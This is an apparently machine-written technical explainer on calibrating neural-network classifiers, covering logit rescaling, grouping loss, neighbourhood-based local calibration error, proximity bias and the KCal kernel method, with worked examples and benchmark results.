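# Calibrating classifiers by reshaping their learned features

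## Calibration, features and what rescaling the logits can change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of animal. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and they give a probability for every class. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often each class occurs. If it gives each of a thousand tissue samples a 30 per cent chance of being malignant, about three hundred of them should be malignant. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on these probabilities. A doctor deciding on a biopsy has to weigh a needless procedure against a missed cancer, and the right choice depends on how likely cancer is.

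Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a small five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The picture has since become more mixed. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that large models trained with a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated. Miscalibration persists when training repeats the same examples many times, as in fine-tuning and much work with tabular data.

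The usual way to calibrate a classifier is to rescale the trained network's outputs without changing the network itself. Another family of methods changes the features, the network's internal description of an input, so that examples with similar features have labels in the proportions the network predicts. Whether this is worth the extra effort depends on what rescaling leaves uncorrected.

### From an input to its probabilities

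Take a single image x. The backbone, which is the whole network except its last layer, turns the image into a vector of numbers h. These are the features. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer then multiplies the features by a matrix W and adds an offset b:

z = Wh + b

The result z holds one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

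pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the first, and its probability, 0.67, is the classifier's confidence.

Both of the last two steps lose information. Softmax loses very little. As Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would have given the same result. The final layer loses far more. With ten classes, it reduces 2,048 numbers to ten, so a feature vector can move in a great many directions without changing any logit, and two images with plainly different features can have identical logits.

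### What calibration demands, and how to measure it

Confidence calibration, the weakest of the common definitions of calibration, requires that a share c of all predictions made with confidence c be correct. Out of a hundred predictions at 0.8, eighty should be right. Because this definition covers only the predicted class, it can miss large errors in the probabilities of the other classes. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the stage of a cancer. The model's top guesses may be right as often as its confidence implies while its probabilities for a rare state, halfway between benign and malignant, are badly off.

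Class-wise calibration covers each class separately: among all inputs for which class k gets probability c, a share c belongs to class k. Strong calibration conditions on the whole vector of probabilities at once,

P(y = k | p) = pₖ for every class k,

so that among inputs given the vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the three classes must occur at just those rates. A strongly calibrated classifier meets the two weaker conditions as well. Checking it is another matter, because a classifier with many classes hardly ever produces the same vector twice, and Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, who call the property joint calibration, note how many samples an estimate would need.

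In practice most papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the n test predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A bin whose predictions average 90 per cent confidence and are right 80 per cent of the time contributes 0.1 times its share of the data to the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can also cancel, so, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, a low ECE does not imply calibrated predictions at any specific point. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the most common class, with confidence equal to that class's share of the data, has an ECE of zero apart from sampling noise.

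Two other scores do penalise such a classifier. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the class that occurred. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability vector and the vector that has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. For the three-class prediction above, the NLL is 0.41 and the Brier score 0.18 if the first class is the true one. If the third class is the true one, they rise to 2.41 and 1.33. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true class probabilities.

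### Calibration and refinement

A proper score mixes two kinds of error, and a standard decomposition separates them. Write C for the class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction p. Then

expected score = E[d(p, C)] + E[e(C)]

where d is a measure of distance and e a measure of uncertainty, both fixed by the choice of score. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance between p and C, and e is Σₖ Cₖ(1 − Cₖ). For NLL they are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the entropy. The first term is the calibration error: how far the predictions lie from the frequencies behind them. The second is the refinement error: how uncertain the label remains for somebody who knows only the prediction. A classifier with good refinement separates cases that turn out differently, even if the values it attaches to them are wrong.

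The refinement error has two parts, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) illustrates with a small example. Two kinds of input are equally common. One belongs to the positive class 90 per cent of the time, the other 10 per cent. A classifier that predicts 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs are positive. Yet its mean squared error is 0.25, while a forecaster able to tell the two kinds apart would get 0.09. That 0.09 is due to chance, and no better model of these inputs could remove it. The other 0.16 is the grouping loss, which arises from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

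### Rescaling the logits

Post-hoc calibration corrects a finished classifier's probabilities in a separate step, usually with a calibration set, labelled examples kept out of the main training. Temperature scaling is the simplest version and still the standard one. It divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above one flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the earlier prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 becomes roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. One chooses T by minimising the NLL on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this problem is convex in 1/T and has a single solution as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong. At that solution, the average NLL on the real labels equals its expected value if the labels were drawn from the rescaled probabilities.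 If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the fit drives T towards zero and the predictions towards certainty, which is a real danger when the set is small.

Temperature scaling is now an option in the widely used library scikit-learn, and it has begun to influence the main training too. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping training when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest. They argue from the decomposition that training may as well concentrate on refinement, because temperature scaling can remove calibration error later but leaves refinement unchanged.

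Since T is positive, temperature scaling keeps the logits in the same order, so the top class and the accuracy don't change. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted offset for each class, and applies softmax again. This requires 110 fitted numbers for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, found that it overfits when there are many classes. Dirichlet calibration can also reorder the classes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the logits or in the log-probabilities that keeps the top class for every input.

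Reordering the classes does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In tests by Barbera and colleagues on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration raised accuracy from 67.0 to 69.0 per cent, while temperature scaling, which cannot change the order of the classes, left it at 67.0. A gain in accuracy after calibration therefore does not prove that a method has found new information in the features, because the vector of probabilities can already hold information that is lost when the classifier simply picks the largest.

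Both methods compute corrected probabilities g(z) from the logits z alone, so two inputs with equal logits must get equal corrections. With temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, two inputs whose logits differ only by a constant must also get equal corrections, because their probabilities are already the same.

Berta and colleagues prove that the lowest expected score any function of the predictions can reach equals the refinement error. A bigger calibration set helps in finding the function that reaches this minimum, and a more flexible family of maps may come closer to it, but neither can lower the minimum itself. In the terms of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, recalibration can reduce only the calibration term. Reducing the grouping loss requires a different score or representation that retains more of the information in the input.

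### Two regions with the same prediction

An appendix to the paper by Barbera and colleagues illustrates the floor with a toy example. A binary classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.6 throughout two separate, equally large regions of the input space. The examples are 55 per cent positive in the first region and 65 per cent positive in the second.

A confidence bin that holds both regions has an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of (0.55 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.6, so it contributes zero to ECE. Strong calibration also holds, since the two classes occur at rates of 0.6 and 0.4 among all inputs with the prediction (0.6, 0.4). The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated here by every definition given so far, even though its confidence on every input differs by five percentage points from the accuracy in that input's region.

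Now suppose somebody tries to recalibrate. Whatever the map, it has to send 0.6 to one value q, the same in both regions. The average squared distance from the true rates is

½(q − 0.55)² + ½(q − 0.65)²

which is smallest at q = 0.6, where it equals 0.0025. The best available correction is to do nothing. Moving q to 0.65 would repair the second region and double the error in the first. The original example has six regions, and its target is a cleverer sort of calibrator, one that uses the density of the data around an input together with the score. The two regions happen to be equally dense, so that does not help either.

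The difficulty disappears if the two regions lie in different parts of the feature space. A final layer can then give them different logits, and the predictions can be 0.55 and 0.65. A measure of error computed among neighbours in that space, such as the local calibration error in the next section, would also have revealed the original fault.

In this example, perfect features would lower the expected squared error only from 0.24 to 0.2375, and the NLL by about 0.005. No prediction would change, since both rates are above one half. But the grouping loss grows with the square of the gap between the rates. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux describe a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns 0.6 to two subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and one in which only 20 per cent do. If the subgroups are equally large, the grouping loss is 0.16, which is 64 times the loss in the first example.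 They also estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss in real networks by splitting the inputs that share a score into regions of feature space and comparing the share of positives in each. They found a loss in pre-trained vision and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

Small gaps can matter too, depending on the decision. Suppose a treatment does more good than harm only when the probability of disease exceeds 0.62. If a model assigns 0.6 to every patient, nobody is treated, although half of the patients have a probability of 0.65 and would benefit. With a threshold of 0.5, the same error would not change any treatment decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives general bounds on the utility that a classifier still loses to grouping after recalibration. Recalibration recovers most of the recoverable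 utility in some cases, but in others the grouping loss dominates and only further training helps.

Telling regions apart takes many labelled examples. With a hundred from each region, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a true gap of 0.10 is hard to detect. With a thousand from each, the standard error drops to about 0.02. Any method that tries to match local frequencies needs enough labels in each region, so it needs more labels in total as the regions get smaller.

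### Where the features can change

One option is to intervene in the backbone during the main training, by adding a term to the objective that depends on how examples lie relative to one another. Every layer can then adapt to this term. NeSCal, the method of Horowitz and Gal, adds a penalty whenever neighbouring examples receive different predictions. It does not always train the backbone, though. In their experiments on product reviews, they kept the language model that encodes the text fixed, and the penalty acted only on a small network on top.

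The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train a projection, a smaller network that maps the backbone's features to new ones. The projection can be trained on the original training set or on a calibration set. The training set has plenty of labels, but the backbone has already fitted its examples, so their features tend to form cleaner groups than those of new inputs, and the class frequencies among neighbours may look too clear-cut. The backbone has not fitted the calibration examples, so their neighbourhoods better represent those of new inputs. However, there are usually far fewer calibration examples, and the projection has many more parameters to fit than a single temperature.

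"Training-time calibration" describes the first of these interventions accurately. The term fits a projection over a frozen backbone only loosely, whichever data the projection is trained on, because the projection is trained after the classifier it corrects. Barbera and colleagues fit their method, LoCal Nets, on the calibration set and call it "representation-level post-hoc calibration". Horowitz and Gal also count it among the post-hoc calibrators, alongside temperature scaling.

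Where a method intervenes also limits what it can repair. If the backbone gives the two regions of the example different features and only the final layer merges them, a new projection with its own final layer can separate them, and so could a post-hoc method that reads the unchanged features. If the backbone maps both regions to the same point, only a change to the backbone can separate them.

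## How calibration is defined and measured within a neighbourhood

The most direct way to check a prediction of 0.6 for one image would be to collect many independently drawn labels for that image and count how many match the predicted class. Ordinary datasets do not allow this, because each image occurs once and has one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that estimating the true class probabilities of single inputs is impossible in general. ECE avoids the problem by pooling all inputs that receive similar confidence, however different the inputs are. Local calibration instead pools inputs that are close together in a feature space and requires their predictions to match their class frequencies.

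### Estimating class frequencies from neighbours

Write hᵢ for the features of example i, and yᵢ for its label as a vector, with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. A kernel κ turns the distance between two feature vectors into a weight, which is large for near neighbours and small for distant ones. The Nadaraya-Watson estimate of the class frequencies around example i is the weighted average of the other examples' labels:

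θᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Σₗ κ(hᵢ, hₗ)

The weights add up to one, so θᵢ is a list of class frequencies directly comparable to the predicted probabilities. θᵢ leaves out example i's own label, which would otherwise get the largest weight.

The bandwidth γ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. One possible kernel is exp(−d²/γ), where d is the distance between two feature vectors. As an illustration, suppose a data point in a two-class problem has five neighbours, with label 1 marking the positive class.

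| Squared distance | Label | Share of weight, γ = 1 | Share of weight, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

With a bandwidth of 1, the two nearest neighbours hold about three quarters of the weight. Both are positive, and the estimated frequency of the positive class is 0.81. With a bandwidth of 10, the farthest neighbour counts about two thirds as much as the nearest, and the estimate drops to 0.64, close to the unweighted share of three in five.

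The effective sample size, 1 / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ², measures how many labels effectively contribute to the estimate. It would be five if all five neighbours counted equally, and one if a single neighbour had all the weight. Here it is 4.9 for a bandwidth of 10, 3.2 for a bandwidth of 1, and 1.3 for a bandwidth of 0.1, where the estimate depends mostly on the nearest neighbour's label.

Whether 0.81 or 0.64 is the better estimate depends on how the true frequency of positive examples changes with distance. If it falls, the wide kernel's estimate is biased, because it includes labels from places with other frequencies. If it stays the same, the narrow kernel's estimate is noisier than it needs to be, because it uses fewer labels. In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) ran a simulation with known probabilities and found that neighbour frequencies were more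 accurate than softmax near the class boundary but less accurate over all test points.

With unlimited data, both errors can vanish. The standard conditions are that the bandwidth γ shrinks to zero while nγᵐ grows without limit, where n is the number of examples and m the number of feature dimensions. (Here γ is a length; in the kernel above, the corresponding length is √γ.) Because of the exponent m, halving the radius of a neighbourhood takes 2ᵐ times as much data to keep the same number of neighbours. That is four times as much in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as much in fifty, if the data fill all fifty. Real features seldom do, so less data is needed in practice, but neighbourhoods in a high-dimensional feature space are still usually either wide or nearly empty.

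### The definition and the scores

Barbera and colleagues define multiclass local calibration by comparing each prediction with the kernel estimate. A classifier is locally calibrated with tolerance ε if

‖pᵢ − θᵢ‖₁ ≤ ε for every example i

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over the classes. Suppose that the classifier gives the example above a 0.7 chance of being positive. With a bandwidth of 1, the prediction is 0.11 too low for the positive class and 0.11 too high for the negative one, so it needs a tolerance of 0.22. With a bandwidth of 10, the same prediction is 0.06 too high for the positive class. The bandwidth has changed the size of the error and its direction.

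The scores are older than this definition. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, introduced the local calibration error (LCE) for the confidence in the predicted class alone. At an example x it is

LCE(x) = | Σⱼ κ(x, xⱼ)(cⱼ − aⱼ) / Σⱼ κ(x, xⱼ) |

where cⱼ is the confidence on example j, and aⱼ is one if the predicted class was correct and zero if not. The sums cover only examples in the same confidence bin as x, so a neighbour has to resemble x both in its features and in the confidence it receives. The maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest LCE(x) in the dataset.

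Barbera and colleagues extended both scores to the whole probability vector. With K classes and n examples,

LCE = (1/nK) Σᵢ ‖ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ‖₁

MLCE = maxᵢ ‖ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ‖₁

Here j again runs over the examples in the same bin as i, and the weights sum to one within the bin. Binning the full probability vector would create far too many bins, so they computed the scores class by class. For each class, they sorted the examples into 15 bins by the probability predicted for that class and dropped bins with fewer than 20 examples. They then took a weighted average of the class results.

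Unlike the definition, the scores include example i among its own neighbours. An isolated example is then compared mostly with itself, so a confident mistake there produces an error close to one. This makes MLCE hard to lower and interpret. It stayed above 0.6 for every method and dataset that Barbera and colleagues tried, which probably reflects a few isolated mistakes more than poor calibration across any region of the feature space.

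LCE can reveal errors that cancel within a confidence bin. Luo and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In its best-calibrated bin, average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.0061, while the average LCE was 0.0411. Some of that gap is noise, because LCE averages absolute values, so chance errors in different neighbourhoods cannot offset one another. A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9, checked against an effective sample of 100 neighbours, would show an average error of about 0.024. An LCE therefore needs to be compared with the value a calibrated classifier would get from the same effective number of neighbours.

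### Bias and variance in the LCE

Barbera and colleagues prove an upper bound on the LCE of a classifier that is locally calibrated with tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

LCE ≤ ε + V + B

V = (2/n) Σᵢ √( log(2nK/δ) / (2nᵢ) )

B = (L/n) E[ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖hⱼ − hᵢ‖₁ ]

where nᵢ is the effective sample size around example i, and L limits how fast the predicted probabilities can change as the features move.

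V is the variance term, which allows for having few labels. In the worked example, widening the bandwidth from 1 to 10 raises the effective sample size from 3.2 to 4.9 and lowers that example's share of V by about a fifth. B is the bias term, which grows with the weighted average distance to the neighbours. The same widening raises that average from 0.69 to 1.03 when d is the distance, so B increases by about half.

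The bound includes B because LCE replaces the example's own prediction with an average over its neighbours, whose predictions may differ more the farther away they are. A wide kernel also blurs the labels, as described above. The bound omits this second bias by assuming that the reference frequencies come from an arbitrarily large separate dataset and that their kernel estimate has converged on the true frequencies.

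The bound gives the direction of the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a bandwidth. The CIFAR-10 test set in these experiments had 22,500 images. Even if every image counted equally in every neighbourhood, V would be about 0.038 at δ = 0.05, more than twice the uncalibrated ResNet-50's measured LCE of 0.015.

Researchers choose the bandwidth by trial. Luo and colleagues plotted the MLCE of their ImageNet classifier against the bandwidth. At very small bandwidths the MLCE was one, the worst possible score. At large bandwidths it approached the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, and they prove that the MCE is its limit as the bandwidth grows. They chose intermediate values of 0.2 for features reduced to three dimensions with t-SNE, a technique for visualising high-dimensional data, and 0.4 for features reduced to fifty dimensions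 with principal component analysis. Barbera and colleagues used 10, about the smallest value at which their own method trained stably, and kept it for the evaluation. These bandwidths are not comparable because the features and their scales differ.

### Proximity bias

Classifiers tend to be badly calibrated where examples lie far apart, which is also where labels are scarcest. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) call this proximity bias, meaning that among examples with the same confidence, those in sparse regions are classified correctly less often.

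They tested 504 pre-trained ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they measured the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the feature space. They sorted the images into five equal groups by this distance and kept the densest and the sparsest. They drew 10,000 images from the dense group and matched each with an image of similar confidence from the sparse group, then did the same in the other direction. They discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05.

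A rank-sum test found a significant difference in accuracy between the matched groups in over 80 per cent of the models, or 72 per cent after correcting for multiple tests. The samples were large enough for the test to detect a gap of about one percentage point, so these shares indicate how common the bias is but not how large. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the bias. Overfitting may be part of the cause, since accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images in sparse regions, but only 0.6 points higher in dense ones.

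ECE can fail to detect the bias at all, as it did with the error in the earlier example of two regions with the same prediction. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a dense and a sparse group of equal size, where confidence is 0.7 throughout but accuracy is 0.9 in the dense group and 0.5 in the sparse one. The ECE is zero, but their proximity-informed ECE is 0.2 because it groups examples by proximity as well as confidence. But this measure doesn't depend on where the examples lie, so it would be zero for the two regions in the earlier example, which are equally dense. LCE would detect the error there as long as the bandwidth is small compared with the distance between the regions.

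Local calibration should in principle limit proximity bias. Barbera and colleagues show that if a classifier is locally calibrated with tolerance ε, the class frequencies of a dense and a sparse group with the same predictions differ by at most 2ε, given enough data to make sampling error negligible. But a good local calibration score is weakest as evidence in sparse regions, where proximity bias is likely to be worst. Kernel estimates are least reliable there, as Barbera and colleagues acknowledge, because the neighbours are either few or far away. Sparse regions also limit Luo and colleagues' guarantee for LCE, because the number of examples it requires grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest expected kernel weight around any point. Halving that weight multiplies the required data by sixteen.

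### Does local calibration imply strong calibration?

Barbera and colleagues describe local calibration as a geometric refinement of strong calibration, and sufficient for it in the limit of unlimited data. Their theorem states that, in this limit, local calibration with tolerance ε keeps the following quantity below ε:

M(f) = Σₖ P(y = k) · E[ |P(y = k | x) − fₖ(x)| ]

where fₖ(x) is the predicted probability of class k. They call M a calibration error, but it differs from the error that strong calibration concerns. Strong calibration conditions on the predicted vector p. M conditions on the input x itself, so it measures the error in estimating the true class probabilities. For the two regions with rates of 55 and 65 per cent and a prediction of 0.6, strong calibration holds exactly, yet M is 0.05.

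The implication does hold in the limit, and the theorem proves a stronger result than its name suggests. Errors at different inputs with the same prediction can cancel when averaged, but the size of the average error cannot exceed the average size of the errors. A classifier with small errors at nearly every input is therefore close to strongly calibrated. The converse is false, as the two regions show. This stronger result requires kernel estimates that approach the true probability at each input, so the bandwidth must shrink towards zero while every neighbourhood keeps enough data.

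With a fixed bandwidth, local calibration does not imply strong calibration. Suppose that half of all examples sit at one point of the feature space and are all positive, while the other half sit at a second point and are all negative. Let the squared distance between the points be 1.39 and the bandwidth 1, so that an example at the other point counts a quarter as much as one at the same point. The kernel estimate at the positive point is then

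1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

and at the negative point it is 0.2. To be perfectly locally calibrated, a classifier must predict 0.8 where every example is positive and 0.2 where none is. It would violate strong calibration by 0.2 at both points, and a classifier that correctly predicted 1 and 0 would violate the definition of local calibration.

The LCE ranks these two classifiers in the opposite order, giving the correct one a score of zero and the locally calibrated one 0.2. Each classifier's predictions for the two points fall into different confidence bins, so examples at one point don't affect the score at the other. If the bandwidth were a quarter as large, the kernel estimate at the positive point would be 0.996, and the conflict would almost disappear. Real feature spaces have no such clean gaps, and with a fixed bandwidth the definition favours somewhat overcautious predictions wherever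 class frequencies change quickly.

### A perfect score from useless features

So far the argument has treated the feature space as given. But a network may discard information when it computes features from the input, and a kernel on those features can recover only the class frequencies conditional on the information that remains.

The class frequencies given a network's features are always calibrated, whatever information the network has discarded. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove that, for any function h of the input, a classifier that outputs the class frequencies given h(x) is strongly calibrated. The inputs for which this classifier outputs a vector q may have different values of h, but the class frequencies are q for each of these values, so they are also q for all of these inputs together.

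If h keeps all the information in the input, the classifier outputs the true class probabilities. If h maps every input to the same point, the classifier always predicts the base rates, meaning the overall share of each class.

If ten classes are equally common and the features are identical for every image, all distances are zero. Every example then has the same kernel weight at any bandwidth, and the frequency of each class in every neighbourhood is 0.1. A classifier that predicts 0.1 for each class has an ECE, LCE and MLCE of zero, apart from sampling noise, but its accuracy is 10 per cent and its NLL is 2.30. The uncalibrated ResNet-50 of Barbera and colleagues does worse on all three calibration scores, despite an accuracy of 88.4 per cent and an NLL of 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

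A smaller loss of information can have the same effect. A network that maps cats and dogs to the same features can match the class frequencies there perfectly by predicting 0.5 for each, so agreement with neighbours is not evidence of refinement.

The score can also change when the predictions do not. Dividing all features by √10 and multiplying the final layer's weights by √10 leaves the logits unchanged but reduces every squared distance to a tenth. This has the same effect as raising the bandwidth from 1 to 10, which in the worked example would lower the estimated frequency from 0.81 to 0.64. An LCE therefore means little unless its author states the feature space, any rescaling or reduction of dimensions, the kernel and the bandwidth. If two methods are each scored in their own learned feature space, comparing the scores cannot separate better predictions from differences between the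 spaces.

A fixed feature space avoids that problem. For images, Luo and colleagues measured distances with features from Inception-v3, a separately trained network, whichever classifier they were testing. They caution that the score's quality depends on the feature space's quality, but they have evidence that a sensible choice detects real differences. They trained classifiers on neighbourhood crime rates, on criminal reoffending and, in two versions, on photographs of faces. For each they found the largest calibration error within any group, such as people of one race or with one hair colour. The correlation between this worst group error and MLCE was 0.57 to 0.80, although MLCE uses no group labels, while its correlation with ECE was between −0.20 and 0.10.

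Holding the feature space fixed does not help when the aim is to train the features. If the objective rewards only agreement between predictions and neighbourhood frequencies, a constant representation is among its best solutions. To rule this out, the objective must also reward features that separate the classes. One way is to score the neighbourhood frequencies against the true labels with NLL, because a constant representation yields only the base rates, which score poorly.

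## KCal: predicting from neighbours in a learned projection

KCal, short for kernel-based calibration, predicts class probabilities from the class frequencies among nearby labelled examples. It learns new features for finding those neighbours by scoring the frequencies against the true labels. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2022) presented it as a replacement for a trained classifier's final layer, so the backbone stays the same but the probabilities no longer come from logits.

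KCal combines two older ideas. In 2004, Jacob Goldberger and three colleagues developed neighbourhood components analysis, which learns a linear transformation of the data that makes an example's neighbours good predictors of its class. Its purpose is accuracy rather than calibration. Luo and colleagues used kernels to recalibrate classifiers, but they kept the features fixed and adjusted only the confidence in the predicted class. KCal learns features for a kernel estimate to calibrate the probabilities of all classes. Later work on reshaping features builds on this combination, and Barbera and colleagues name KCal as the method closest to their own.

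### How it works

KCal freezes the backbone of a trained network and adds a projection Π that turns each feature vector h into a shorter vector u = Π(h). The projection has two layers and a shortcut that adds the first layer's output to the second's, so it can act as a linear map if that works best. Lin and colleagues gave u 32 entries in most experiments and 128 for ImageNet. A single linear layer did almost as well, with accuracy within one percentage point of the two-layer version on all eleven combinations of data and network they tried.

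To classify a new input, KCal compares its projected features u with those of every example in the calibration set. The probability of class k is that class's share of the total kernel weight:

pₖ(x) = Σ(i in class k) κ(u, uᵢ) / Σ(all i) κ(u, uᵢ)

This is the kernel estimate of the previous section, with calibration examples as the neighbours. A typical kernel is exp(−d²/2b²), where d is the distance between u and uᵢ and b is the bandwidth. The probabilities add up to one by construction. Methods that calibrate each class separately have to rescale their probabilities afterwards to achieve this, which can undo part of the correction.

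KCal trains the projection on the original training set, which has far more labels than the calibration set. Each training step draws 64 examples to classify and 20 other examples of every class to act as possible neighbours. The formula above gives a prediction for each of the 64, and gradient descent adjusts the projection to lower their average NLL. The two groups must not overlap, because if an example could be its own neighbour, a projection that scattered all the examples far apart would get a perfect score.

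Drawing 20 examples of every class makes rare classes look as common as frequent ones, so KCal multiplies each class's kernel sum by the number of training examples in that class. For example, the training set of IIIC, a collection of brain recordings, has 3,305 seizures and 42,228 recordings labelled "other". Suppose the 20 sampled seizures have a total kernel weight of 10 around some recording, the 20 "other" examples have a total weight of 1, and the remaining classes have none. The predicted probability of a seizure would be 10/11, or 0.91, without the correction and 33,050 / (33,050 + 42,228), or 0.44, with it.

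A simple random sample of the same size, 120 recordings, would not need this correction, but it would contain only about four seizures, so the estimate for that class would be very noisy. Lin and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, using equal numbers from each class minimises the average variance of the estimated probabilities.

The bandwidth b stays at one while the projection trains, because the projection can achieve the same effect by scaling its output. KCal then chooses b by cross-validation on the calibration set, again minimising NLL. This step is necessary because the best bandwidth depends on how many neighbours are available, and the calibration set is much smaller than the training set.

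KCal learns its distances from the backbone's training examples, whose features look too cleanly grouped. But it uses held-out examples to set the bandwidth and to supply the labels behind its predictions.

### What the predictions converge to

Lin and colleagues prove that, as the calibration set grows and the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate, KCal's predictions converge to

P(y = k | Π(h))

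the class frequencies given the projected features. These are not the class frequencies given the input, so no amount of calibration data can recover a difference that the backbone or the projection has discarded.

The theorem of Vaicenavicius and colleagues implies that KCal is still strongly calibrated in this limit, regardless of how well the projection was trained. The projection affects only the refinement of KCal's predictions.

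The speed of convergence depends on the number of projected dimensions d and on m, the number of calibration examples in the rarest class. KCal in effect estimates the density of each class around u. The squared bias of this estimate is proportional to b⁴ and its variance to 1/(m·bᵈ). The sum of the two is smallest when b shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(d+4)), and the mean squared error of the density estimate then falls in proportion to

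m^(−4/(d+4))

In two dimensions, a hundred times as many examples cut this error to about 5 per cent of its former value. The same increase cuts it to 22 per cent in eight dimensions, 60 per cent in 32 and only 87 per cent in 128. Halving the error requires 512 times as much data in 32 dimensions and more than eight billion times as much in 128.

A second theorem bounds the largest strong calibration error over all inputs, but the bound can fail with a probability of up to K/m plus a smaller term, where K is the number of classes. The ImageNet experiment had 1,000 classes and an average of 25 calibration images in each, so K/m is at least 40 and the theorem guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for CIFAR-100, which had 100 classes and about 50 images in each. The theorem also assumes that every class has some minimum density everywhere in the projected space. Training works against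 this assumption because it rewards projections that move the classes apart.

The practical case for KCal therefore rests on experiments. When Lin and colleagues varied the projection's dimension d from 8 to 128, accuracy and calibration showed no steady trend, although the theory predicts much slower convergence when d is large. Real features probably occupy far fewer dimensions than the projection has.

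### Results on images and medical recordings

Lin and colleagues compared KCal with the uncalibrated network and eight other calibration methods in twelve settings. Seven used photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The other five used medical recordings from IIIC, whose six classes are seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other"; ISRUC, which has sleep recordings in five stages; and PN2017, which has heart recordings in four classes. They repeated each experiment ten times, reshuffling the calibration and test data.

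Their main measure was class-wise ECE, the average of the ECEs for each class's probability. The table gives it in hundredths and accuracy in per cent. ViT is the image network used for the CIFAR-100 figures.

| Data | Accuracy, uncalibrated | Accuracy, KCal | Class-wise ECE, uncalibrated | Class-wise ECE, Dirichlet | Class-wise ECE, KCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIC | 58.5 | 66.3 | 7.96 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
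| IIIC, separate patients | 58.7 | 61.7 | 8.07 | 5.13 | 4.68 |
| ISRUC | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.49 | 2.71 | 1.90 |
| ISRUC, separate patients | 75.1 | 76.1 | 4.48 | 4.18 | 3.82 |
| PN2017 | 54.7 | 60.4 | 12.17 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100 (ViT) | 92.1 | 92.4 | 5.90 | 4.64 | 4.32 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 | 79.6 | 2.96 | 5.60 | 1.94 |

KCal had the lowest class-wise ECE in eight of the twelve settings. It had the best average rank among the ten competitors on class-wise ECE (1.8), accuracy (2.7) and a Brier score computed for the predicted class alone (2.1). On ordinary ECE it came fourth, with an average rank of 3.8, behind Gaussian process calibration, Dirichlet calibration and a spline-based method.

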